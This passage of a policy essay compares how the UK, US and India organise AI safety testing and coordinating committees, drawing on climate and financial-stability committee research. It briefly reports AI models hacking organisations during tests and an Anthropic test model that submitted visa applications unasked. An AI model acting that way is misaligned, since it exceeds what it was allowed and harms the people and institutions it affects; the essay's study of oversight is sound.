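The first months don't show whether the institute's place in government affected what ministers did. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department on how to contain AI agents that cause harm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also promised to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents. The next day senior officials admitted to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government had not decided how or when to act on AI safety, according to the committee's chair, quoted in *House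 of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AI models had hacked several organisations during tests that year, so ministers might have made the same plans wherever the institute was.

The US centre has moved closer to the White House in a less formal way. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told AP that the White House had recently sought informal reports from the centre's staff. Critics fear that the White House will mute findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The centre had already stopped publishing by August, so the new arrangement may not be the reason. But informal reporting makes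 it hard for Congress to know whom to question, because the Commerce Department is still officially responsible for the centre.

### The US order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a programme for testing powerful AI models before release. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has no single lead agency. It makes three members of the cabinet jointly responsible:

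- the Treasury Secretary
- the Secretary of War, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks
- the homeland security secretary, through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

They have to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST).

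The order gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, with a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is above the threshold and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The White House had finalised the framework by early August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The order creates no compulsory licence, so a company can refuse to take part, or take part and release a model that did badly.

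The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others from the War Department. The Commerce Secretary is not on this list. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a given model meets it, with no outside check. The text clearly lets the director set the threshold, but on individual models it provides only that developers can consult "the Federal Government". Still, an agency with its own secret threshold will probably have the main say on which models cross it.

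The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI can influence the programme only through NIST's director, who has also been CAISI's acting head since July. It keeps its own agreements with companies, which cover public safety as well as national security (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*), and it convenes a group of experts from several agencies. The Commerce Secretary had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, but companies now have a second contact with far greater resources. By late August, a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

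### What a security agency notices and misses

Staff at a security agency know how real attackers work and can see intelligence about them, so they can judge whether a model would help a hostile state, which is harder to tell from a laboratory test. They can also keep results secret, which matters if a published test would show people how to build a weapon. NSA testers would have understood the water plant finding at once, but nobody could have insisted on the six-week delay. The plant's operators might still have benefited, because the order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and promises local utilities better access to security tools.

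Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to trust the tests or correct mistakes in them. The White House does not plan to publish the details of its framework, according to Semafor's *View*, a commentary from August 2026. The commentary accepts that secret tests inspire little confidence and that nobody approves medicines this way. But it argues that the science is too young for the government to have much to hide, and that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start in cyber attack and defence. If so, the NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers and may want a model's hacking skills for itself, which would give it less reason to ask the developer to remove them.

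Security officials can also aim to promote AI. A presidential memo in June 2026 pressed national security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force meant to keep the United States ahead of other countries. Clayton argued that being first would make it easier to deal with the risks (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). An official who believes this will see delay as a danger in itself and may resist it as firmly as an economics minister would.

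The order's tests also cover only hacking. They do not check whether a model could deceive its developers, give dangerous medical advice or help someone make a pathogen. CAISI could examine some of these problems under its own agreements if it had the staff. Other kinds of host can also narrow the work. Britain's institute set bias aside while it belonged to a technology ministry. There is a case for narrowing the work, because 100 people cannot study every harm from AI and other regulators can deal with discrimination. But a government that relies on a security agency has to assign the remaining risks to another body.

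Liu proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the government's tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. But they work under contract to the department that contains the NSA, so they would be more independent of the industry than of the NSA, whose tests they would check.

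### An independent body

Britain's earlier plan would have given its institute more freedom than any of these hosts allows. After Labour took office in 2024, it intended to use an AI bill to make the institute an "arm's length" body, according to eWeek. Such a body is publicly funded, but ministers do not run it day to day. The 2026 transfer moved the institute further from that independence.

Independence would mainly protect what the institute concludes and publishes. No minister could reword a finding, and the director could criticise the government's growth policy in public. But the institute would have to replace much of what it gets from being inside government. The Prime Minister might do less to negotiate access to American models, and intelligence agencies might share less with an outside body. The institute would also have a greater need for a legal right to test models.

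A body can also be called independent but have little independence in practice. AP describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the head of NIST is running it and the White House has reportedly asked its staff for informal reports.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority belongs to a ministry but is outside its minister's chain of command. As a compromise, the British institute could stay in the Prime Minister's office on similar terms. It would keep its contacts and its links with the intelligence agencies, and its director would decide what to test and what to publish. Ministers would then have to put up with critical reports from inside the Prime Minister's office.

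## Who chairs, in climate policy and in AI

An institute free to publish its findings still needs ministers to act on them, and most governments decide whether to act in a committee. The chair can usually influence the result more than any other member. Governments have given the role to prime ministers, to ministers for the economy or the environment and, for AI in the United States, to the director of national intelligence. They have tried most of these arrangements in climate policy since 1990. Research on climate committees rarely examines the chair directly, so much of the evidence comes from individual cases, especially in Germany.

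### What a chair controls

The chair usually decides what the committee discusses and in what order. An item that comes last in a long meeting may get five minutes. The chair also decides when the committee meets, which can matter more. In the water plant example, the committee meets once before the company releases its model and not again until well after. A worried chair could call a special meeting for the next morning, while one who would rather avoid the subject could leave it for the second meeting and never have to argue against delaying the release.

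Many committees of ministers reach decisions without voting. The chair sums up what the committee has agreed, and the summary stands unless somebody objects immediately. Suppose two ministers want the company to wait six weeks before releasing the model, one opposes this and a fourth wants to hear more. The chair could conclude that the committee leans towards a delay, or that members disagree and will return to the question next month. Both would be honest summaries, but under the second the company releases the model on schedule.

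The chair's ministry often also provides the secretariat, so its staff handle the committee's business between meetings, when much of the bargaining takes place. They can tell a friendly ministry what is coming weeks before the others find out. A chair may also choose who leads the sub-groups, and therefore who writes the first draft on each subject.

Members can keep some control over the agenda and the minutes. When Germany's working group on climate adaptation, which the environment ministry leads, met on 4 July 2014, members began by approving the agenda and the minutes of the previous meeting, according to Interministerielle Arbeitsgruppe Anpassungsstrategie's *Tagesordnung zur 18. Sitzung* (2014). Checking the minutes makes it harder for a chair to record a decision that nobody made. Approving the agenda protects members less, because if a member asks for a new item at the start of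 a meeting, nobody will have read a paper about it.

### Four kinds of chair

| Chair | Main advantage | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Can settle disputes between ministries | Has little time | Britain's AI Cabinet Committee |
| Promoting ministry | Knows the industry and its plans | Colleagues judge it by growth | India's AI Governance and Economic Group |
| Protective ministry | Wants to reduce the risk | Often weaker than economic ministries | Germany's climate adaptation group |
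| Security official | Understands hostile uses of AI | May overlook other harms | The US Super Intelligence Force |

A head of government has authority that no other chair has. *Negative Koordination in der Klimapolitik* (Hustedt 2014) takes up Scharpf's argument that ministries negotiate more effectively when a minister or the cabinet must approve the result, because officials then have to take part and reach a decision. When the Prime Minister chairs the committee, that higher authority is part of the negotiation. But a minister who loses the argument then has nobody left to appeal to. In Britain, a deadlocked committee turns to the full Cabinet, which the Prime Minister also chairs.

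An environment ministry cares about the subject it leads on, but it usually has less bargaining power than the main economic ministries. AI is harder still, because governments rarely have a ministry whose main purpose is to protect people from it. A government that wanted a chair focused on protection would have to create a new ministry or pick one that covers only part of the danger, such as an interior ministry, which knows about crime, or a health ministry, which knows about medical software.

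There is a reasonable case for letting the ministry that promotes an industry chair the coordinating body, provided its minister wants to propose safety measures. Companies and other economic ministries tend to trust that ministry, and critics cannot easily dismiss a safety measure as hostile to business if the industry minister proposed it.

A security official who chairs a committee brings to it the same secrecy and narrow view of harm that a security agency brings to testing. The other members can partly make up for this, because the chair has to listen to them and they may raise dangers that the agency would miss.

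### Comparisons of climate committees

Three researchers read what 44 governments had told the United Nations about their climate policies between 1990 and 2020, and filled some gaps from laws, websites and newspapers. They covered 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and six large economies outside it, including China, India and Russia. They found 119 coordinating bodies.

For each body they recorded eight features, such as whether the head of government took part, whether it had a clear hierarchy and whether academics or government agencies were involved. They then used k-means clustering, a statistical method that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups so that the cases in each group are as similar as possible. It produced five groups:

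| Does the head of government take part? | Who else is involved | Share of bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Strong role for academics and government agencies | 14% |
| Yes | Cabinet ministers, with few experts or outsiders | 31% |
| Yes | Political bodies below cabinet level, with companies and campaigners but few experts | 35% |
| No | Mostly cabinet ministers, with expert committees but few agencies | 16% |
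| No | Government agencies coordinate, with little political involvement | 3% |

Heads of government took part in three of the groups, which together make up about four-fifths of the bodies, but only 14 percent of bodies had both a head of government taking part and strong expertise. The second and third groups in the table grew fastest. This may mean that climate change had become more important to governments, or that leaders wanted to be seen dealing with it.

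These results concern the chair only indirectly, because a head of government can take part in a committee's work without chairing it. The researchers also recorded which ministry led each body but did not use this to group the bodies, so the groups provide no evidence on whether an environment ministry makes a better chair than an economics ministry.

The link between the type of body and a country's climate results is also weak. Countries with bodies in the researchers' first group, such as Switzerland, tended to score better on an index of climate performance. But Russia, Turkey and the United States also had such bodies and scored badly, while the Netherlands scored well with a body from the second group. Many countries had several bodies of different kinds, so the researchers did not calculate any correlations. Governments also described their own committees, and the governments proudest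 of their climate policy may have reported the most.

Another comparison, by Guy, Shears and Meckling (2023), concerns whether a country has a coordinating body at all. They argue, according to a report from Ariadne (2023), a German research project on the energy transition, that coordinating bodies, climate framework laws and research bodies help put climate policy on the political agenda. If the same is true of AI, having a committee could bring some attention to safety whoever chairs it, though the committee might still give safety little weight.

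The Ariadne researchers compared Germany, Sweden, Britain and Australia. They searched more than 31,000 papers and found only about 30 on how climate institutions affect policymaking, some of which proposed effects without testing for them. They added 22 interviews but acknowledge that their method cannot establish cause and effect.

There is reason to be careful about copying another country's committee, because it may not work under a different political system. Suppose a British committee works because the Cabinet Office has power over other departments. A similar committee might fail in Germany, where Article 65 of the constitution protects each ministry's independence from the chancellor's office. The same caution applies to AI. A prime minister in a coalition may have to bargain over a decision that a British Prime Minister with a large majority could announce without negotiation.

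### Two German committees

Germany has had one climate committee led by the environment ministry and another chaired by the chancellor. In 2008 the cabinet adopted a strategy for adapting to climate change and set up an adaptation group to turn it into a plan. The plan was supposed to list, in order of priority, measures that several ministries would carry out together.

Hustedt interviewed officials from the ministries in the group and analysed the 2011 plan. The plan listed 134 activities, mostly projects of single ministries, but did not rank them, and the common aim was vague. Hustedt attributes this mainly to negative coordination. She adds that the environment ministry collected information from the other ministries without getting them to share it with one another.

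The environment ministry had a chair's usual powers and an interest in the subject, but it could not get the transport or farm ministry to do anything they would not have done anyway. A safety-minded ministry that chaired an AI committee could easily have the same problem, and its plan could be a well-written list of the ministries' existing projects.

Chancellor Angela Merkel set up the climate cabinet in March 2019 to cut emissions. She chaired it herself, and its members included the finance minister and the ministers responsible for transport, farming and buildings. By September it had agreed on a package that included a price on carbon dioxide from heating and transport fuels. A law passed that December set emission limits for each sector, which made cutting emissions part of the job of ministries that had often left it to others.

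This was more than the adaptation group achieved in three years, and it took six months. The law made each ministry answer for its own sector, but 26 later interviews with policymakers and others involved in climate policy suggest that it did little to improve coordination between sectors. The chancellor's authority was apparently enough to make ministers accept burdensome obligations, but it did not turn negative coordination into positive coordination.

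The two committees also differed in ways unrelated to the chair. Ministers sat on the climate cabinet, and officials sat on the other committee. Cutting emissions imposes costs on voters now, so it needs political backing, while adapting to climate change can often proceed as technical work. In 2019 the government faced mass protests and binding European targets. With another chair, the climate cabinet might have been slower or weaker, but it would probably have produced something.

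Accounts of a committee's leadership can differ even on basic facts. A comparison of 44 countries puts the adaptation group in its first category, in which the head of government takes part and experts are strongly involved. Hustedt describes an environment ministry bargaining with ministries that wanted to protect themselves. The two descriptions could both be accurate if somebody from the chancellor's office attended, but anyone who relied on the classification would expect far more of the group than it delivered.

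The adaptation group has lasted longer than the climate cabinet. In 2024 the environment ministry still led it, and every federal ministry was a member, according to Umweltbundesamt's *The German Strategy for Adaptation to Climate Change 2024* (2024). An earlier group on reducing carbon dioxide, set up in 1990, produced six reports by 2007. The climate cabinet disappeared, and before the next government took office in 2025, Germany's expert council on climate asked for it to be brought back with the support of a strong coordination unit in the chancellor's office, Clean Energy Wire reported.

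### Moving climate policy between ministries

In 2018 China moved climate policy from the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, to a new Ministry of Ecology and Environment. The common argument is that climate policy gained a dedicated environmental ministry but lost power. The commission could build climate goals into its plans for energy and industry, while the ministry has to persuade the commission to do so. The ministry does have more experience enforcing limits on pollution.

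Germany moved climate policy in the opposite direction in 2021, when a new government combined it with the economics ministry. The benefit, according to the Ariadne report, was that a more powerful ministry took charge of climate policy. But the expert council concluded that the combined ministry had not helped, because ministries such as transport and agriculture were still responsible for cutting emissions in their own fields. Climate policy returned to the environment ministry under Chancellor Friedrich Merz (Federal Environment Ministry, *Carsten Schneider appointed German Environment Minister*).

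Neither case isolates the effect of changing the lead ministry, because economic growth and energy prices affect emissions far more quickly, and the German arrangement lasted less than four years. Still, both suggest that a lead ministry's power matters mainly for activities it controls. China's planning commission had considerable control over energy. The greater standing of Germany's economics ministry was of limited use for cars and cattle, which it did not control.

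A technology ministry that chairs an AI committee may control subsidies, data centre policy and the government's contacts with developers, so it can do a lot to influence how companies build and release models. It has little say over how hospitals, police forces or water plants use them. If a government transferred the chair to its interior ministry, the new chair might be more willing to advocate for safety but have less influence over the companies. Britain's move to the Prime Minister's office in July 2026 avoids this trade-off because the Prime Minister outranks both ministries.

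### Britain's AI Cabinet Committee

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) devotes one sentence to the committee, whose purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement does not name the other members, include terms of reference or give a date for the first meeting, so it is not yet clear whether the home secretary has a seat or who will write its papers.

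By then Burnham had already done much without the committee. Over the previous weekend he had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how worried they were about the pace of progress. After a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, he ordered an investigation and asked the Cabinet Secretary to review every department's cyber defences. A technology minister could have asked other departments to check their systems, but those departments could have found reasons to delay.

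The AI Security Institute also wrote directly to Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). He read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. The institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

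The official in the water plant example had no such direct route. The letter is the best sign so far that moving the institute to the centre of government has given it a way to bypass the people who write summaries. But it was a single letter in the week of a major cyber-attack, when a Prime Minister would have wanted to hear from the institute wherever it sat in government. A better test will come when there is no crisis and the institute has bad news about a company that Burnham hopes will invest.

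His interest in AI is also recent. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that the subject seemed "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July. He told the Liaison Committee that colleagues had to persuade him to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, and that he was now very relieved he had. He deserves credit for changing his mind. But the episode also shows that when the head of government chairs, much depends on that person's priorities, and on whether somebody else in the government understands the subject well enough to change them.

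The committee could make the Prime Minister's attention less important, because it would give other ministers a regular occasion to raise the subject. He can get a quick response with a phone call, but a well-staffed committee can check three months later whether departments did what they promised. If the AI Taskforce supplies the staff, the officials who follow up on safety will also be responsible for growth.

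### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and shares its leadership with three others: Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

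At least one member of the group Clayton chairs, the Vice President, clearly outranks him. Clayton can set the agenda and assign work, but he cannot give Bessent orders. His authority depends on the President's support, so in practice the Force is somewhere between a committee chaired by a security official and one chaired by a head of government.

The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the group would commission a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.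 According to a White House account, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September. Michael is responsible for a system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (ways of getting round a model's safety restrictions). The chair and a vice chair from the Pentagon therefore lead the two tasks that involve the most contact with the companies.

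Although the group's chair comes from the intelligence services, its study covers biological risks and "model control and accountability" as well as cyber-security. The tests under the June order are confined to hacking. The incident reports could also reveal behaviour that no tester had thought to look for. Having science advisers write the study may help, since they can call on expertise that an intelligence agency lacks. So far, the Force's powers have limited its work more than its range of subjects has.

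On 3 December members of the Force met six of the companies that signed the accord and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments are more definite than those in the accord, but the companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, and the government has announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

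The same meeting shows how having two jobs can make a body's reassurances less convincing. The officials and the companies jointly repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography, which protects messages and payments, do not pose an immediate and widespread threat. They may well be right, and a panic over bank security would do real damage. But the government is also trying to keep the country ahead in AI, and the companies made the discoveries, so the same assurance would have been more convincing from independent cryptographers.

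### Whether heads of government have time

Japan and South Korea also have their leaders chair these bodies. Japan's 2025 AI law created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the Prime Minister heads and which includes every cabinet minister. South Korea's president chairs its national AI strategy committee. One objection is that people in these jobs cannot spend much time on AI, so their committees will meet rarely or only to approve what officials have already written.

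The adaptation group gives some idea of the workload. The agenda for its 19th meeting, *Tagesordnung zur 19. Sitzung* (2014), set aside four and a half hours on 1 October 2014 for items including a monitoring report and the evaluation of the first action plan. The group was then about six years old, so it had met roughly three times a year. A chancellor would not attend such meetings, and could chair only a handful of Germany's inter-ministerial bodies, which older estimates cited by Hustedt number between 23 and 200.

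A committee close to the leader may still rarely meet. After Jair Bolsonaro won Brazil's 2018 election, his government cut the inter-ministerial climate committee from 17 agencies to eight and put the president's chief of staff in charge. It met twice in Bolsonaro's first year. He had little interest in climate policy, and a committee run from his office was unlikely to press him on it. The Super Intelligence Force, which reports to a president and his chief of staff, will depend just as heavily on what that president wants.

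Three meetings a year would be too few for AI even with an enthusiastic chair. The US testing framework gives the government access to a model at most 30 days before others get it. If a committee meets every 120 days and a warning can arrive at any time, the chance of a meeting within the next 30 days is one in four. The committee would therefore usually not meet in time to discuss a dangerous result before others had the model.

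More frequent meetings would help, but it may matter more who can call an extra one. A Prime Minister can do so within hours, and Burnham acted over a weekend without any committee. But somebody first has to decide that a technical finding is worth the Prime Minister's time, and having him as chair changes little for findings that never reach him.

When Germany's combined economics and climate ministry was new, researchers in the Ariadne project argued that the chancellor's office should play a larger part in coordination, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Whole-of-government approach needed to address climate crisis*. They also proposed standing inter-ministerial working groups to connect the office to the ministries. These groups would do what the adaptation group did in its long meetings, and the chancellor would deal with the few disputes they could not settle.

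For an AI committee, this would mean a working group of officials that met every week or two. The technology and interior ministries would share the chair and the drafting, and either could put an urgent finding on the Prime Minister's agenda without the other's permission. The Prime Minister might then need to meet the full committee only a few times a year. Someone from the safety institute could also sit in the group, to catch dangers that neither ministry regards as its own.

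## Who has a seat, and how many

If no member of a committee recognises a danger, it may never be discussed, whoever chairs the meeting. India is a useful case because a panel proposed members for the country's main AI committee in November 2025, and the government appointed a rather different group five months later. The best statistical evidence on membership comes from finance, where two economists compared how 58 countries organise themselves to prevent banking crises.

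### India's ten seats

India created its AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026. The founding memorandum from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), lists ten members. MeitY has three of the seats. Its minister chairs the group, its junior minister is vice-chair, and its Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, is the convener. A convener usually calls meetings and circulates papers.

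Three more members work on the economy: the Chief Economic Adviser, the chief executive of NITI Aayog (the government's policy think-tank) and the Secretary of the Department of Economic Affairs, which is part of the finance ministry. The Principal Scientific Adviser and the Secretary of the Department of Science and Technology represent science. The last two seats belong to the Department of Telecommunications and the National Security Council Secretariat, which supports the Prime Minister's national security adviser.

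Several ministries that might have to deal with an AI accident have no seat, including Home Affairs (which is responsible for policing), External Affairs, Defence, Health and Labour. Without the labour ministry, the group will still have to assess how AI will affect jobs. Business Standard reported that the group's early plans gave priority to health care, agriculture and education. None of the ministries responsible for those areas is a member, and neither is any regulator.

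India's AI Safety Institute has no seat either. It belongs to MeitY's national AI programme, so MeitY's members would speak for it. If the institute had made the water plant finding, the security secretariat's representative would be the member most likely to understand the danger, but would see whatever version of the finding MeitY put in the papers.

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) had suggested a broader group with a chair from outside the ministry, even though three of the ministry's own officials were on the drafting committee.

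| | Proposed in November 2025 | Appointed in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of Electronics and IT |
| Electronics and IT ministry | One seat | Three seats, including the chair |
| Economy | NITI Aayog | NITI Aayog, Chief Economic Adviser, Economic Affairs |
| Science | The chair, his office, Science and Technology | Principal Scientific Adviser, Science and Technology |
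| Telecommunications | The department | The department |
| Security and foreign affairs | Home Affairs, External Affairs | National Security Council Secretariat |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition and data protection, plus others such as the central bank | None |
| AI Safety Institute | No seat | No seat |

The proposal comes to 15 seats if it includes every regulator the drafters listed as an example. They called the list illustrative, so the government was free to change it. Under both versions, the institute could send risk assessments to the group only as a non-member.

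Rank may be why a minister is the new chair. A minister can commit his own department and take a dispute to the Cabinet, while the Principal Scientific Adviser has no large ministry behind him. Leaving out the regulators kept the group small. It also spared the central bank and the competition authority, which are supposed to act independently of ministers, from having to settle policy in a meeting that a minister chairs.

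But the Guidelines also make regulators responsible for monitoring harm from AI in their fields. If criminals began using AI to empty bank accounts, the Reserve Bank of India would probably know before anybody in the group did. The Secretary for Economic Affairs could pass its warning to the group if the Reserve Bank asked him to and he thought it important enough.

### How "Economic" entered the name

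On 15 February 2026, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, still called the planned body the AI Governance Group. The new word came from the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual report on the economy, which the finance minister had presented to Parliament on 29 January (Bhanote, *Economic Survey 2025-26*, 2026).

The Economic Survey's chapter on AI, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, proposed an AI Economic Council separate from the governance group. One of the council's most urgent jobs would be to control how fast India adopts AI, because replacing workers too quickly could destabilise a country with so much labour. It would work with companies on a ten-year plan showing which jobs and regions AI would affect. One of its principles was "Sequencing over Speed". The council could sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot"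 and "defer", depending on whether the data, skills and laws were ready and whether workers could adjust.

In April the government merged the two proposals. IndiaAI's *Government of India Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* names both the Guidelines and the Survey as sources of the idea, and the group's terms of reference include the three categories of use almost unchanged. MeitY's memorandum for the group's expert committee, issued the same day, still uses the name "AI Governance Group", so the new name may have been a late decision.

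The word "Economic" is therefore misleading about what the merger added. The Guidelines had already given the governance group the job of promoting AI. The Survey's contribution was mostly about slowing AI down where it would hurt workers. The drawback of the merger was that the power to recommend "defer" went to a group under the technology minister, when the Survey had wanted a separate institution to have it.

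The Survey also compares AI to nuclear energy and medicines, which need institutions that constrain them as well as institutions that support them. It warns that AI could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen, and it calls for regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It says publishing the results of safety evaluations should be a "non-negotiable condition". The Guidelines demand less of developers because they rely mainly on voluntary measures.

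The economists' caution has limits, though. The same chapter recommends allowing experiments first and imposing binding duties only where the risks are greatest, and the main risk it discusses is to jobs. An official who relied on it might want to delay a system that replaces call-centre workers but have much less to say about a model that can hack into a water plant.

### What a seat count misses

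India's group has three economic members and one security member. The Chief Economic Adviser, whose office prepares the Economic Survey, may be one of the members most willing to defer a use of AI, so this imbalance may be less worrying than if every economic official favoured speed. In the previous year's edition, the office had already warned companies that careless use of AI would bring strong pressure for regulation, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Warns that India's Labour Market Faces a Greater Threat*.

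The categories are also a matter of judgement. If only the members from the technology and telecommunications ministries count as promoters, there are four out of ten. Adding NITI Aayog, Economic Affairs, and Science and Technology, which all want India to develop and use AI, brings the total to seven. Neither count is wrong, but they could support opposite conclusions about the group.

Members with one seat each can still have very unequal influence. India's group has two ministers and eight officials or advisers, and a civil servant who disagrees with a minister in a meeting usually won't repeat the objection. Most seats go to named posts, but the security secretariat sends a "representative", who could be anyone from a deputy national security adviser to a middle-ranking officer.

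Staff matter as well. MeitY can draw on the national AI programme and the safety institute when it prepares a paper. An adviser with a small office can question the paper's conclusions but cannot easily produce a competing analysis before the meeting.

Finally, the ten seats represent only seven institutions. Three belong to MeitY, whose members will not publicly disagree with one another, and the Chief Economic Adviser and the Secretary for Economic Affairs both work in the finance ministry.

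The number of institutions on a committee affects how likely it is to notice a danger. If each institution independently has a one in five chance of recognising the water plant problem from a vague phrase in the papers, the chance that at least one of *n* institutions recognises it is 1 − (4/5)^*n*. That is 89 percent with ten institutions, 79 percent with seven and 49 percent with three. A larger committee is better at noticing dangers as long as the extra members know different things, but it may find it harder to agree on what to do.

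### Committees that guard against financial crises

Finance offers a way to test whether larger coordinating bodies find it harder to act. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks, bank regulators, securities regulators and finance ministries each saw part of the danger. Many governments later brought them together in financial stability committees. In *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Edge and Liang (2020) studied 58 countries, of which 12 had such a committee before the crisis and 47 had one by 2017. The paper tests whether the committees' design affected the use of one cautious measure, the countercyclical capital buffer.

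A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The buffer is extra capital that the authorities can require when risks are building up across the financial system, such as when lending is growing very fast. For a bank with $100 billion of loans, after adjusting for how risky they are, a 1 percent buffer means another $1 billion of capital. Banks usually have a year to raise it. In a downturn the authorities can drop the requirement immediately, so that banks can take losses and keep lending.

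Raising the buffer is politically similar to delaying an AI model. It imposes costs during a boom, when most people are benefiting from easy credit, to make a later crisis milder or prevent it. Officials who raise the buffer can seldom prove they were right.

Fourteen of the countries had set the buffer above zero by May 2019. Edge and Liang used a logit model, a standard method for outcomes that are either yes or no, to find out what these countries had in common. If *p* is the probability that a country uses the buffer, the model has the general form

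log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bG* + *cX*

Here *G* describes how the country organises financial stability, and *X* covers economic conditions such as credit growth. A positive *b* means that countries with a given feature are more likely to use the buffer. Edge and Liang also controlled for how badly the crisis hit banks, because a country that was hit hard might be more likely both to build a strong committee and to use the buffer.

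Countries with small committees were much more likely to use the buffer than countries with large ones. Twenty-nine of the 47 committees had four or more agencies, and countries with committees of that size were less likely to act than countries that left the job to a single agency. Edge and Liang attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating more agencies, which fits Scharpf and Mohr's arithmetic on vetoes. The finding on committee size may be less secure than the others, because the abstract of their 2022 journal version repeats the results on powers and finance ministries but does not mention the number of agencies.

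To measure committees' strength, Edge and Liang recorded whether each one had a legal basis, a designated chair, a voting process and useful powers, then used cluster analysis to group similar committees. The strongest group had 13 committees with all four features. Only two of these could set the buffer themselves. The other 11 had to rely on weaker tools such as "comply or explain", under which an agency must follow the committee's advice or explain why it hasn't.

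Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest. Their decisions also responded more to credit growth, which suggests they were reacting to risk and not using the buffer just because they had it. But Edge and Liang do not claim that these decisions were right, and a government that already wanted to act may have created a strong committee for that purpose.

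Most governments did not give their committees such powers. Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability*, which gives an earlier count, concluded that the arrangements seemed designed more for sharing information than for acting. Edge and Liang think many politicians created committees mainly to show voters they were responding to the crisis. A government under pressure over AI could do the same, and well-chosen members would make its response more convincing.

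Committee strength made no difference to another safeguard, the extra capital that the most important banks must hold at all times. International standards largely determine the amount, so a committee has little to decide. For AI too, a committee's membership and powers should matter most where the law leaves officials a choice. If a law required a delay for every model above some level of hacking skill, who sat on the committee would matter less.

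India's group has seven institutions, which would be large for a financial stability committee. But banking crises have fairly well-known warning signs, while AI can cause harm in almost any ministry's field, so the comparison doesn't show that India should cut the group to three. India could keep the deciding group small and send its papers to many more ministries, each with the right to attend when an item concerns it. The April memorandum contains no rule on inviting other ministries.

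### Whether economic ministries weaken caution

Edge and Liang's most surprising result is that the probability of using the buffer varied with who had authority over it. The probability was around 45 to 50 percent where the finance ministry or the committee could set the buffer, or where the committee had a formal role in advising on it. That was three times the probability in countries where the existing bank regulator made the decision.

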